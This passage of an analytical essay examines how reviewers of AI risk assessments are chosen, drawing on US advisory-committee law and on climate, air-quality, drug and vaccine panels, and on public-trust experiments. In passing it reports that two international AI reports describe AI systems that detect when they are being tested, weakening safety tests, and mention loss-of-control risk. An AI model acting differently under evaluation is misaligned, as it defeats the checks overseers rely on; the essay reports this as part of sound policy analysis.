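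The thirteen would still decide what to endorse. One co-chair, Sacks, has already taken a side in a dispute related to the control of AI models. He has warned that overzealous testing could slow their release and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This is a respectable view, and the National Academies would call it a point of view rather than a conflict of interest. They would also look for someone with the opposite view, and it's hard to find one among the current members.

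The commissioner has also limited the choice of remedies. The task force aims to deal with AI threats through voluntary standards rather than mandatory federal restrictions, according to Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The White House said the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The council could still find that voluntary measures aren't enough, but the task force has shown little wish to hear that.

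The task force has until about the middle of February 2027, 120 days in all, to make its recommendations. The council's report would have to arrive before then to be of much use, which leaves at most four months to cover three large subjects. By early November the White House had not published a draft.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

US law limits how a president can use an advisory committee. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that business interests were using these committees to influence the government in private. The Act covers committees that the president or an agency sets up to get advice, unless all the members are federal employees.

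A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. Whoever creates the committee must take steps to keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing its advice. The committee must have a written charter, announce its meetings, generally open them to the public, keep minutes and make its papers available, with exceptions for such things as classified material.

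The Act thus leaves the choice of members to the government and is meant to limit the damage a bad choice could do. It doesn't require an open call or an outside screening body, and it doesn't itself bar people with financial stakes, which separate ethics laws address.

How far the Act binds Trump's council is a little uncertain. His order assigns the president's duties under the Act to the energy secretary, but only "insofar as" the Act "may apply". The same wording, which looks like an escape clause, appeared in Biden's order for his own council. Lawyers have long doubted how far Congress can regulate the way a president takes advice. In 1989 three Supreme Court justices argued that Congress could not constitutionally apply the Act to the advice a president seeks when choosing judges.

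Biden's council worked in the open. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the minutes of the April 2024 meeting at which the council voted on its AI report, lists the members who took part, including Su, people from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and academics such as the mathematician Terence Tao. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, spoke publicly about the need to watch for AI's "possible downsides", FedScoop reported. Company people can evidently discuss risk in a public meeting, but this report was about using AI in scientific research, a subject that didn't threaten anyone's business.

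The rules under the Act also generally let a subcommittee meet in private if it reports only to the full committee. Subcommittees do most of this council's work, so the public may see the final discussion and vote without learning which warnings were cut from earlier drafts.

The balance requirement is harder to enforce, because what counts as balance depends on the committee's purpose. In 1983 a federal appeals court considered a committee of mostly corporate executives that President Reagan had set up to look for savings in government. Anti-hunger campaigners complained that nobody on it represented people who relied on food aid. The court sided with the government, because the committee's job was to apply business methods to federal management.

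By that reasoning, a council full of executives may be balanced enough to advise on beating foreign competitors, but its balance is much harder to defend when it reports on whether the executives' own products are dangerous. The October commission may therefore have given critics a better legal argument than they had in March, although judges disagree about whether courts can rule on balance.

In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on law enforcement, whose members all came from law enforcement, had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He later allowed it to publish its report with a notice saying so. Environmental groups have since used the Act against the Energy Department's hand-picked climate group. A government can still rely on a report that carries such a notice, but everyone else has a reason to discount it.

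The council also has to last long enough to finish. Trump's original order would have ended it on 23 January 2027, about three weeks before the task force's deadline. The Federal Register (2025) records that he continued it by another order in September 2025.

### Pressure on experts who are already in place

Choosing experts carefully is not enough if the government can later dismiss them, or keep them in their jobs but change whom they report to. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of volunteer science advisers.

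This seems to be happening at the government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre tests individual models rather than writing broad assessments, but its results are an obvious source for the council's report. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. They had security reasons, since a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help an attacker.

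In October a White House official said three senior people from the centre would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

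Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that the centre has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it could use any extra money the new arrangement brought.

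The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the new task force and the science council's risk report. That is an odd reassurance, because Kratsios co-chairs the council. If the council's report relies on the centre's results, he will supervise some of the people who produce the evidence and help lead the body that judges it. He may be scrupulous in both roles, but he is also in charge of the president's technology policy.

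There is no evidence so far that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could hardly tell because the centre no longer publishes its assessments. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Publishing a short version of each assessment, without the details that would help an attacker, would let other researchers compare the centre's results with their own.

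## Does the way of choosing reviewers change what a report concludes?

All four views about who should choose reviewers depend on two assumptions, that the selection method changes who gets a seat and that who gets a seat changes the findings. The first is easy to confirm. The US president filled most of his science council with technology executives, while only a handful of the UN panel's forty members work for companies. The second is much harder to establish, because reviewers are supposed to follow the evidence, and two honest panels with the same evidence might approve much the same text.

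### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 qualified people could review a chapter on whether AI systems might escape human control. Sixty of them rate the risk high, 40 rate it low, and the panel has 20 seats. Choosing reviewers at random would, on average, seat 12 people who rate the risk high and 8 who rate it low.

Now suppose a nominator fills the seats and is three times as likely to pick any given person from the second group. The panel would then have about 7 people from the first group and 13 from the second. All of them are qualified, and nobody has taken instructions.

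An independent body could make the final appointments instead, but how much this helps depends on the length of the nominator's list. A list of 40 names would contain about 16 people who rate the risk high and 24 who rate it low, a slightly weaker tilt because the nominator starts to run out of preferred candidates. From that list, the independent body can pick 12 who rate the risk high and 8 who rate it low. If the nominator sends only 20 names for the 20 seats, 7 who rate the risk high and 13 who rate it low, the body can reject the list but can't change its balance. The length of the list can therefore matter more than who makes the final appointments. The UN General Assembly voted on forty names for forty seats, so it too could reject the list but not change its balance.

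A longer list of nominees gives more power to whoever picks from it, so a short list is safer when the nominator is neutral and the minister making the appointments is not.

Outsiders would struggle to detect the tilt. Only about one fair draw in a hundred from this pool would seat seven or fewer people who rate the risk high, so a panel with 7 such people and 13 others should look suspicious to anyone who knows the pool. Someone who believed that experts were evenly divided would expect a result like that about one time in ten and might not be suspicious. To judge the UN panel this way, readers would need to know what its 2,600 applicants thought about AI risk, and the UN has published nothing on that.

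A tilted panel's effect on the findings depends on how the panel agrees on its text. If a simple majority decides whether to call the risk high, only the fair panel will do so. If the rule requires two-thirds, neither panel has the 14 votes it needs to conclude anything. If the panels report the range of opinion, both will say that experts disagree, but they will describe different views as the more common one. If a chair writes the text after hearing comments, as in the *International AI Safety Report*, the two versions might be almost identical. The example also assumes that nobody changes their mind after reading the evidence, though some reviewers probably would.

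### Five authors chosen by the energy secretary

A recent example comes from climate science. In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, chose five scientists to write a report on how greenhouse gases affect the United States. He did so shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). All five (John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer) were already known for questioning mainstream climate science or policy. In his foreword, which Curry (2025) reproduced on her blog, Wright called them "a diverse team of independent experts".

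They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good. According to the Department of Energy (2025), they also found that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. On the day their report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, citing the report 22 times in the proposal.

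In a 459-page reply, more than 85 scientists called the report biased and full of errors. The National Academies' self-funded study, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), found that the evidence for the EPA's finding had become stronger since 2009. The National Academies described the evidence of harm as "beyond scientific dispute".

Two groups drew on much the same body of research within a few months and left readers with nearly opposite impressions. The choice of people seems to explain much of the difference, and McKitrick, one of the report's authors, expected other people to disagree with it. In an email that a court later ordered the government to release, he imagined an academies review that would call the report "unfortunately biased and incomplete". The email appears in *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), a post on RealClimate,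 a climate science blog openly hostile to the group.

The comparison is not quite fair because the two groups answered different questions. The academies asked whether emissions harm health and welfare. The five authors also considered what it would cost to reduce emissions and how much good US action would do. Someone can accept that emissions are harmful and still think a particular policy costs too much. McKitrick says in *How A Highly Politicized "Follow The Science" Crowd Is Using Litigation* that the group quoted extensively from IPCC reports and wanted to explain evidence that public discussion had played down. If he is right, Wright's choice of authors affected their emphasis and judgement more than the data they used, though a minister who reads only the summary would mostly see that emphasis and judgement.

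McKitrick also says that the group demanded and received complete editorial independence, and never met the EPA team working on the 2009 finding. The emails complicate this a little. *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), by the Environmental Defense Fund, the campaign group that sued, quotes an official telling the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to that finding. Another message told them that the EPA would wait for their work. McKitrick could still be entirely right about the editing, but a secretary who picks five people whose views he already knows has little need to tell them what to write, so guaranteeing their formal independence does not correct for how he chose them.

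Federal employees reviewed the draft, and the court had to order the government to disclose their names. According to RealClimate, their comments were mostly hostile and led only to trivial edits. Choosing good reviewers does little to balance a one-sided group of authors if the authors can ignore the comments.

### What the court decided

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The Energy Department argued that the group had only exchanged facts with an official, and that the case was moot because the department had since disbanded the group. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the group's five members had given policy advice and that the department had broken the law. They had met in private at least 18 times. The department didn't deny that it had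 failed to assemble a balance of viewpoints, according to a press report reposted by the International District Energy Association (2026).

Young ruled on how the department had formed the group, not on whether its science was right. He was satisfied that releasing the records had remedied the harm from the secrecy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence that it had broken this law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The department had to hand over some embarrassing emails. Its spokesman responded to the ruling by saying that the report remained in the public record, Volcovici reported for Reuters in *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*.

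McKitrick reasonably complains that the IPCC also chooses its authors in secret. But the IPCC's Bureau works from the nominations of many governments and organisations, so no single politician can hand-pick all of a report's authors.

Academies can also choose someone with a stake in the subject. Pielke describes in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* how the academies invited Michael Burger, a lawyer who also works for a firm suing fossil fuel companies, to write the climate chapter of a scientific manual for judges. The Federal Judicial Center, which published the manual with the academies, removed him as an author over a possible conflict of interest. Pielke says, based on emails released by a congressional committee, that Burger kept contributing to the drafts. He also calculates that the chapter took more than 40% of its text on extreme weather from an article Burger had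 led. Pielke is a long-standing critic of how institutions handle climate science, and his account doesn't establish that the chapter's claims are wrong. But it shows that published lists of names are an imperfect way to study selection, because they may leave out someone who influenced the text.

### Three panels on the same pollutant

US air-quality panels offer a better comparison, because several groups answered nearly the same question about fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and dust that people breathe deep into their lungs. The EPA limits the annual average concentration of these particles and must review the limit regularly. A committee of seven outside scientists advises the agency.

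In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on its advisory committees. The rule exempted state and local officials, and it didn't bar people funded by the industries the EPA regulates. Pruitt argued that grant holders couldn't be independent of the agency that funded them. But the EPA funds a lot of research on air pollution, so the rule excluded many of the people who knew the subject best. A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded a separate panel of specialists who had been helping one of the committees review fine particles.

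About twenty of those specialists met anyway in October 2019 and wrote their own advice. The table compares it with the advice the official committee gave two months later and the advice of a new committee appointed under President Biden.

| Group | Who chose the members | Advice on the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| Former specialist panel, October 2019 | The EPA originally; the members then reconvened on their own | Lower it to between 8 and 10 |
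| Official committee, December 2019 | The EPA under President Trump | Most members: keep it |
| Official committee, March 2022 | The EPA under President Biden | All members: lower it, with most favouring 8 to 10 and the rest 10 to 11 |

The EPA kept the limit at 12 in 2020 and lowered it to 9 in 2024. Both decisions were in line with the advice of the committee that the administration at the time had appointed.

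The two groups from 2019 offer the most informative comparison because they considered the same evidence in the same autumn. Newer studies were available by 2022, which could explain some of the change in the official committee's advice. Even the 2019 comparison is imperfect, because specialists who give up their time to contradict the government probably feel strongly about the subject. But the EPA's own staff had also concluded, as the former panel did, that the evidence called the limit into question.

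It is also difficult to say how much the ban on grant holders contributed. Pruitt and Wheeler changed the rule, but they also chose the new members, including the chair, Tony Cox, a risk consultant who wanted stronger proof that fine particles cause deaths. An administrator who wanted a sceptical committee could probably have appointed one without the ban. Two federal courts ruled against the ban in 2020, but the rulings didn't restore the old members or undo the committee's advice.

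Researchers have studied fine particles for decades, with data on millions of people, yet the choice of committee members still seems to have reversed the advice. The effect might be larger for AI, because some of the most important claims about it rest on laboratory tests and theory. On the other hand, the air committee had to recommend a number, so its members had to decide how much protection is enough. Reviewers of AI assessments that make no policy recommendations have fewer occasions to disagree about values.

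### How drug advisers with company ties vote

Researchers can study the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees in more detail, because their members vote publicly on drugs and many have had to disclose financial ties.

Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of US Food and Drug Administration drug advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004 (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, *JAMA*, 2006). At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. When the researchers recounted the votes on specific drugs without those people, the results usually became a little less favourable to the drug, but the majority never switched sides.

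In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied a larger sample of nearly 1,400 committee members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Members without financial ties voted for a company's drug about 52% of the time. Members with ties only to that company did so about 63% of the time, and those who sat on its advisory board did so about 84% of the time. She found no such bias among members who also had ties to the company's competitors.

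The two studies are largely consistent. About 13% of the members in Pham-Kanter's sample had a financial interest. Even if all of these interests had been ties to the drug's maker alone, an 11-point difference in how those members voted would have shifted the expected count on a committee of twelve by only about a sixth of a vote, which would rarely change the outcome. But if ten of the twelve had such ties, the expected shift would be more than one vote, which could easily settle a close decision.

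Neither study can show whether the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already like their drugs. This matters less to someone choosing a panel, because either way a financial tie helps predict how an expert will vote.

For AI, this suggests that a few company employees among many reviewers probably wouldn't change much, while a panel consisting mainly of company people might. Pham-Kanter's finding about competitors is less reassuring here. A doctor who advises three drug companies gains nothing in particular when one of them wins approval, but all the leading AI companies could benefit if an assessment played down a risk common to their products. A reviewer with ties to several of them therefore wouldn't necessarily be neutral. A reviewer's influence on the wording of a long report is also much harder to measure than influence on a drug committee's yes-or-no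 vote.

### Who becomes an IPCC author

For its sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees. With about four nominees for every place, the Bureau had far more room to correct an unbalanced set of nominations than the UN General Assembly had with its closed list.

Researchers have mostly studied who these authors are. Of the 258 climate modellers whom Asatani and colleagues identified as most influential in policy documents, 97 had written for the IPCC, as had over 40% of the top 100. The IPCC may pick people who are already influential, or serving as an author may make them so. The measure is also partly circular, because Asatani and colleagues counted citations in documents that included the IPCC's own reports, where authors can cite their own papers.

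In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Esteve Corbera and colleagues studied who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on reducing emissions. Many of the writers had trained at American and British institutions, whatever their nationality, and a small group of them regularly wrote papers together. The researchers therefore doubted that adding writers from more countries would widen the range of views as much as people had hoped. A similar doubt applies to the nationality limit on the UN's AI panel.

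This is decent evidence that the selection method affects who serves, and some evidence that choosing members of different nationalities may not change the opinions represented. We can't tell from it whether different authors would have reached different conclusions, because nobody has asked a second set of authors to write the same IPCC report.

### The two international AI reports

Two assessments of AI come from panels whose members governments and the UN chose in different ways. The table lists the main findings on risk from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) and the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

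| | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks in seven areas, excluding military uses |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows as AI agents gain autonomy, and reliable methods of control are lacking |
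| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI; it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more | AI can find flaws that people missed for decades, which helps both attackers and defenders |
| Biological weapons | Some developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
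| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far, with some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers | Relative declines for young US workers in exposed jobs, and almost no effect in Danish data |
| Also emphasised | Companies' risk management, technical safeguards, open-weight models | Children's safety, human rights, neglected languages, inequality between countries, the environment |

The reports agree on a good deal. Both describe AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them, and both warn that this is making safety tests less reliable. This agreement may not mean that the facts about AI are clear enough for any competent panel to find, however it was chosen.

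But the two panels weren't independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel, were also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly and borrows its term "evidence dilemma". Because they share people and sources, the panels would probably agree on many things even if both were wrong.

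The differences between the reports don't prove much about the effect of selection either. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* partly to complement the UN panel's work, which partly explains why the UN report covers privacy and the environment more fully. The *International AI Safety Report* uses evidence published before December 2025, while the UN panel could also draw on results from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that had survived decades of human review. This later evidence may help explain why the UN panel sounds more worried about losing control of AI agents. Its members might also have stressed the same evidence differently, but nobody can separate the two explanations from the published texts.

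Parts of the UN report draw on its own members' work. Its explanation of why chatbots write fluently but get facts wrong is adapted from an article that Schölkopf co-wrote. Its claims about neglected languages rely several times on a paper co-written by another member, Anna Korhonen. Tucker and colleagues remark that the report's emphasis mirrors the research of prominent members. This isn't improper, since panels choose experts for what they know, but it suggests that the choice of members can affect which examples and topics get space, even when different members would have reached the same main findings.

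Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who design them. He attributes this partly to Bengio, whose warnings about catastrophic risk focus on what AI systems might do rather than on who builds them.

The complaint about the definition is reasonable, but the evidence for blaming Bengio is weak. The *International AI Safety Report*, which he also chairs, calls general-purpose AI systems "software programmes" and explains how developers build them in stages. If his views had determined the UN panel's definition, that report would probably have the same omission. The wording may have come from another member or from a compromise among forty people.

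### What a clean comparison would need

To test whether the way reviewers are chosen affects a report's conclusions, a commissioner would have to give several panels the same question, the same evidence up to a fixed date, the same deadline and the same rule for deciding the final text. Only the method of choosing members would differ, and no one could serve on two panels. Each method would need more than one panel, because with only one, the influence of a single persuasive member could be mistaken for an effect of the method.

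The candidates should also rate the main risks privately before the selection, and those chosen should rate them again at the end. The first ratings would show whether a selection method had skewed the panel, as in the invented example, and the second would show whether members had changed their minds after months of reading and argument. People who didn't know which panel had written which report could then compare the findings.

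A government could test whether the way of choosing reviewers matters by giving one chapter to several small review panels, each recruited in a different way, and asking each panel what it would change. Governments are unlikely to pay for the same test on full assessments, since the *International AI Safety Report* involves more than 100 experts.

The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* may already have useful data. Government nominees, senior advisers chosen by the chair, companies and civil society groups all comment on the same consolidated draft. The secretariat could count how often each group asked for a stronger or weaker statement of a risk, and how often the writers agreed to the change. The groups also differ in expertise, so any difference in their comments might not come from how they were chosen. But they would all have been commenting on the same text at the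 same time, which isn't true when comparing the two published AI reports.

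## Does it change how far readers trust the conclusions?

Even if two panels chosen in different ways wrote the same report, readers might still trust only one of them.

No published experiment appears to have varied who chose the reviewers of an AI risk report and then measured how far readers trusted it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on food research and environmental advice, a survey on who should regulate AI, and polls taken before and after the US government replaced its vaccine advisers. Most of it is American, and nearly all of it concerns the general public, who are probably the least likely to read such a report. The best available guide to how far governments, researchers and companies trust these reports is what they have done.

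### What a company's presence does to perceived fairness

For *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), Besley, McCright and colleagues recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They described a planned research partnership to each participant, with its members picked at random from the 15 possible combinations of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Participants then rated the partnership's fairness on a seven-point scale, including whether it would hide findings that didn't suit its members.

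The first experiment was about the risks of trans fats, and the second was about possible health benefits of new genetically modified grains. The table shows how much each partner's presence changed the fairness rating.

| Partner | Trans fats (526 people) | Modified grains (627 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Purdue University | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| Government agency | −0.02 | −0.03 |
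| Union of Concerned Scientists | +0.41 | +0.27 |

The effects of including Purdue or the government agencies are too small to distinguish from chance. Including Kellogg's had a large effect, and respectable partners did not cancel it out. In the trans fat experiment, a partnership of all four scored 4.56, lower than every partnership without Kellogg's. Besley and colleagues also asked 222 people to write down what they thought. Of those asked about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problematic partner, and only 30% thought the other members might keep it in check.

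Participants who rated a partnership as fairer were also more willing to use its results, for instance in deciding what to eat. This fits the idea that perceived independence leads to trust, although people might have rated a partnership as fairer because they already trusted the partners.

The agency result is somewhat reassuring for governments, since their involvement did not reduce perceived fairness. But the experiments date from 2015, when the agencies had a better reputation, and neither agency stood to gain from trans fats. A government that is trying to attract AI companies while it commissions a report on their products has more of a stake in the findings. Participants also judged the researchers without being told who had chosen them.

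A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested whether safeguards could repair the damage. In its first experiment, with 1,263 people, adding Kellogg's as a partner lowered the fairness rating by between 0.96 and 1.27 points. A promise to keep the partners at arm's length from the university researchers raised it by 0.42 points, and an independent advisory board raised it by 0.28. In the second experiment, with 1,076 people, the board made no clear difference. Partnerships with Kellogg's scored between 4.45 and 5.20, depending on the safeguards, so even the highest-rated of them scored below every partnership without the company (5.51 to 5.91).

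Of the safeguards tested in these experiments, an independent board most resembles a panel of outside reviewers, and it did little to raise participants' trust. But participants read only a short description of the board, and a list of its members' names might have impressed them more. The researchers chose trans fats as the topic because it wasn't politically divisive, and they expected safeguards to have even less effect where people already had strong views.

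### How the balance of a board matters, and to whom

Real panels usually mix company people with others, so the proportions may matter more than whether any company is present. Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, tested this with a nationally representative sample of 900 American adults. They described the EPA's Science Advisory Board and told each participant that 80%, 50% or 20% of its members were industry scientists and the rest were academics.

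On a seven-point scale, the mostly academic board scored 0.44 points higher than the mostly industrial one on trust to make unbiased recommendations, and 0.32 points higher on trust to use the best available science. An evenly split board scored 0.28 points higher than the mostly industrial one on the first measure, so most of the 0.44-point gain came from removing the industry majority.

These effects are modest and depended heavily on a person's politics. The study estimates that an academic majority raised trust in unbiased recommendations by about 0.9 points for someone two steps more liberal than average on a seven-step scale, but made almost no difference for someone two steps more conservative than average.

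Conservatives rated all three boards about equally, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the industry board. This helps a commissioner, because an academic majority pleased the other group without putting off conservatives.

The president's science council looks most like the industry-majority board, and the UN panel is closer to the academic one. If Americans reacted to AI panels as they did to these boards, they would trust the council's report slightly less, with most of the drop among liberals. But the participants were judging anonymous scientists, and a famous name like Mark Zuckerberg's could affect trust much more, in either direction.

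### When readers already know the findings

Participants in *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020) read about hypothetical EPA boards with different shares of industry and academic scientists and, unlike participants in Drummond and colleagues' experiment, were told what each board had advised. The scenarios drew on the real board's deliberations.

Participants again suspected industry-dominated boards of wanting to protect business, but this time the board's make-up had no detectable effect on how legitimate they thought it was. Recommending stricter control of a risk raised a board's scores for both legitimacy and satisfaction.

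The participants noticed the slant but seem not to have minded it as long as the board was strict. This counts against the assumption that readers trust a panel more when they think it is more independent. The researchers suggest that people use the result as a shortcut for judging how well the board did its work. This is somewhat reasonable, because industry scientists who call for tighter limits on industry are arguing against their own apparent interest.

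The experiments can be reconciled if who is on the panel matters mainly to people who don't yet know the findings. Besley and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may discount results they dislike if they hear them before learning about the process. A commissioner should therefore announce the reviewers and how it chose them well before publication. The UN at least named its panel months before the preliminary report, whereas the White House ordered its council's report without announcing who would write it.

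Most people will first hear of an AI assessment from a headline about its findings, so how its reviewers were chosen probably matters less to them than the first experiments suggest. It may matter more to officials, who often know who is on a panel long before it reports.

Public trust is also a risky way to judge a selection method. If people trust stricter assessments more, a commissioner could get a trusted report by choosing reviewers who were already alarmed, and the high ratings would not show whether the alarm was justified.

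### What people want from those who govern AI

The closest experiment on AI is about who should regulate it, not who should assess its risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked at the national or international level.

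People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That was roughly four times the effect of who had authority, or of whether the regulation was national or international. So the aim of the rules mattered much more than who would make them, which resembles the result with the EPA boards. But unlike a regulator, an assessment can't force a company to do anything, so people may judge it by different criteria.

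Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation, those in China preferred national regulation, and those in the US had no clear preference. Brazilian respondents also showed a slight preference for self-regulation by technology firms. An international panel might therefore reassure readers in Germany more than readers in China, and a panel dominated by people from technology firms might be more acceptable in Brazil than in the UK.

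Well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than other people did. They are the people most likely to read an AI assessment. Preferences about how to regulate AI did not differ by left-right ideology, so the political split over EPA boards may not extend to AI.

There is less survey evidence on whom people trust to judge the risks of AI. An early survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that Americans did not necessarily trust those who develop and manage AI to act in the public interest. But it predates ChatGPT, and its questions about trust didn't cover competence or honesty. Someone might think an AI company has selfish motives and still believe its engineers understand the risks best.

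The missing experiment wouldn't cost much. Half of the participants would read a page from an AI risk report with an alarming finding, and half would read one with a reassuring finding. Within each half, researchers would vary only the sentence that explains who chose the report's reviewers: governments, an academy, a shared process or the president. That makes eight versions. If fairness ratings varied as much as they did in the trans fat studies, about 380 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.28-point difference between any two versions, which is the size of the gain from an advisory board. The experiment would need about 3,000 people in total, roughly a fifth of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample.

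### When the US replaced its vaccine advisers

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, TechTarget reports. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and the CDC usually follows its advice. This is the closest real-world test of whether the choice of members affects trust, because the committee's role stayed the same while its entire membership changed.

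The government said it made the change because there was a crisis of public trust, and that a "clean sweep" would restore confidence. It also complained about the previous administration's appointments. According to AEI, a think tank, thirteen of the 17 members had joined in 2024, which would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, regularly asks Americans whether they trust the CDC at least a fair amount to provide reliable vaccine information. The table combines figures from TechTarget and from the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

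| | September 2023 | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 63% | – | 47% |
| Democrats | 88% | about 70% | 55% |
| Independents | 61% | – | 46% |
| Republicans | 40% | 51% | 43% |

Replacing the whole committee had not restored confidence by January 2026, but it is much harder to say how much damage it did. Before April 2025, when the old committee was still in place, Democrats' trust fell by about 18 points and Republicans' rose by 11, so much of that early movement probably reflects which party held the White House. Democrats' trust fell by about 15 points afterwards.

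The later fall among Republicans is more interesting because their own party had chosen the new members, but it was only eight points. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reports that the January poll covered 1,426 adults with a margin of error of three points. The margin for each party is wider.

Much else happened in those months. Federal health officials withdrew or narrowed recommendations for vaccines against COVID, hepatitis B, rotavirus and other diseases, as Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump* describes. President Trump linked acetaminophen (paracetamol) use in pregnancy to autism, a claim without good support. KFF ran its autumn 2025 poll days later, according to CIDRAP's *New poll*. The government cut the list of routine childhood vaccines in January 2026, the same month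 as KFF's next poll.

Many people also can't have been reacting to the committee's new membership, because they hadn't followed the change. About two months after Kennedy replaced the committee, KFF (2025) found that 40% of Americans didn't know enough to say whether he had changed vaccine policy, and another 7% thought he hadn't.

Another poll suggests that some of the trust went to a professional society. In March 2026, 35% of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the CDC, while 8% had more confidence in the CDC (Axios, 2026). The rest had equal confidence in both, which could include people who trusted neither. This is mildly encouraging for people who want outside bodies to choose the experts. But it may not apply to science academies, because parents meet paediatricians and know what they do, while few people have met a member of a science academy.

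The same poll found that trust in the childhood vaccine schedule had fallen from 71% in June 2025 to 60%. The schedule had changed by then, so some people may simply have disliked the new one.

Medical societies reacted more strongly than the public. The paediatricians' academy sharply criticised the government's changes, and seven medical associations sued the CDC after it narrowed the schedule, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge blocked key parts of the new policy. The dispute was about the advice as well as the advisers, so we can't tell how the societies would have reacted if the new committee had left the schedule alone.

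People can also approve of an agency's work without believing the agency is independent. In a poll reported by PBS, 80% of Republicans approved of what federal public health agencies had done since Trump returned to office, compared with 14% of Democrats. But in a KFF poll, only 33% of Republicans were confident that federal health agencies act without outside interference, compared with 41% of Democrats. The polls used different samples and questions, but together they suggest that many Republicans like what the agencies are doing without thinking them independent.

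### Governments, researchers and companies

Governments show how far they trust an assessment by joining it, voting for it or using it. The United States has now refused to support either international AI assessment, although its own nominee reviewed one and the other, a UN panel, drew its members from an open call. Its main objection to the panel was about the UN's mandate, not how the members were selected.

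The United States didn't object to every expert the UN appointed. According to UNRIC, the General Assembly began the same meeting by appointing an American, Paul Hanna, to the body that inspects the UN's work, and nobody asked for a vote.

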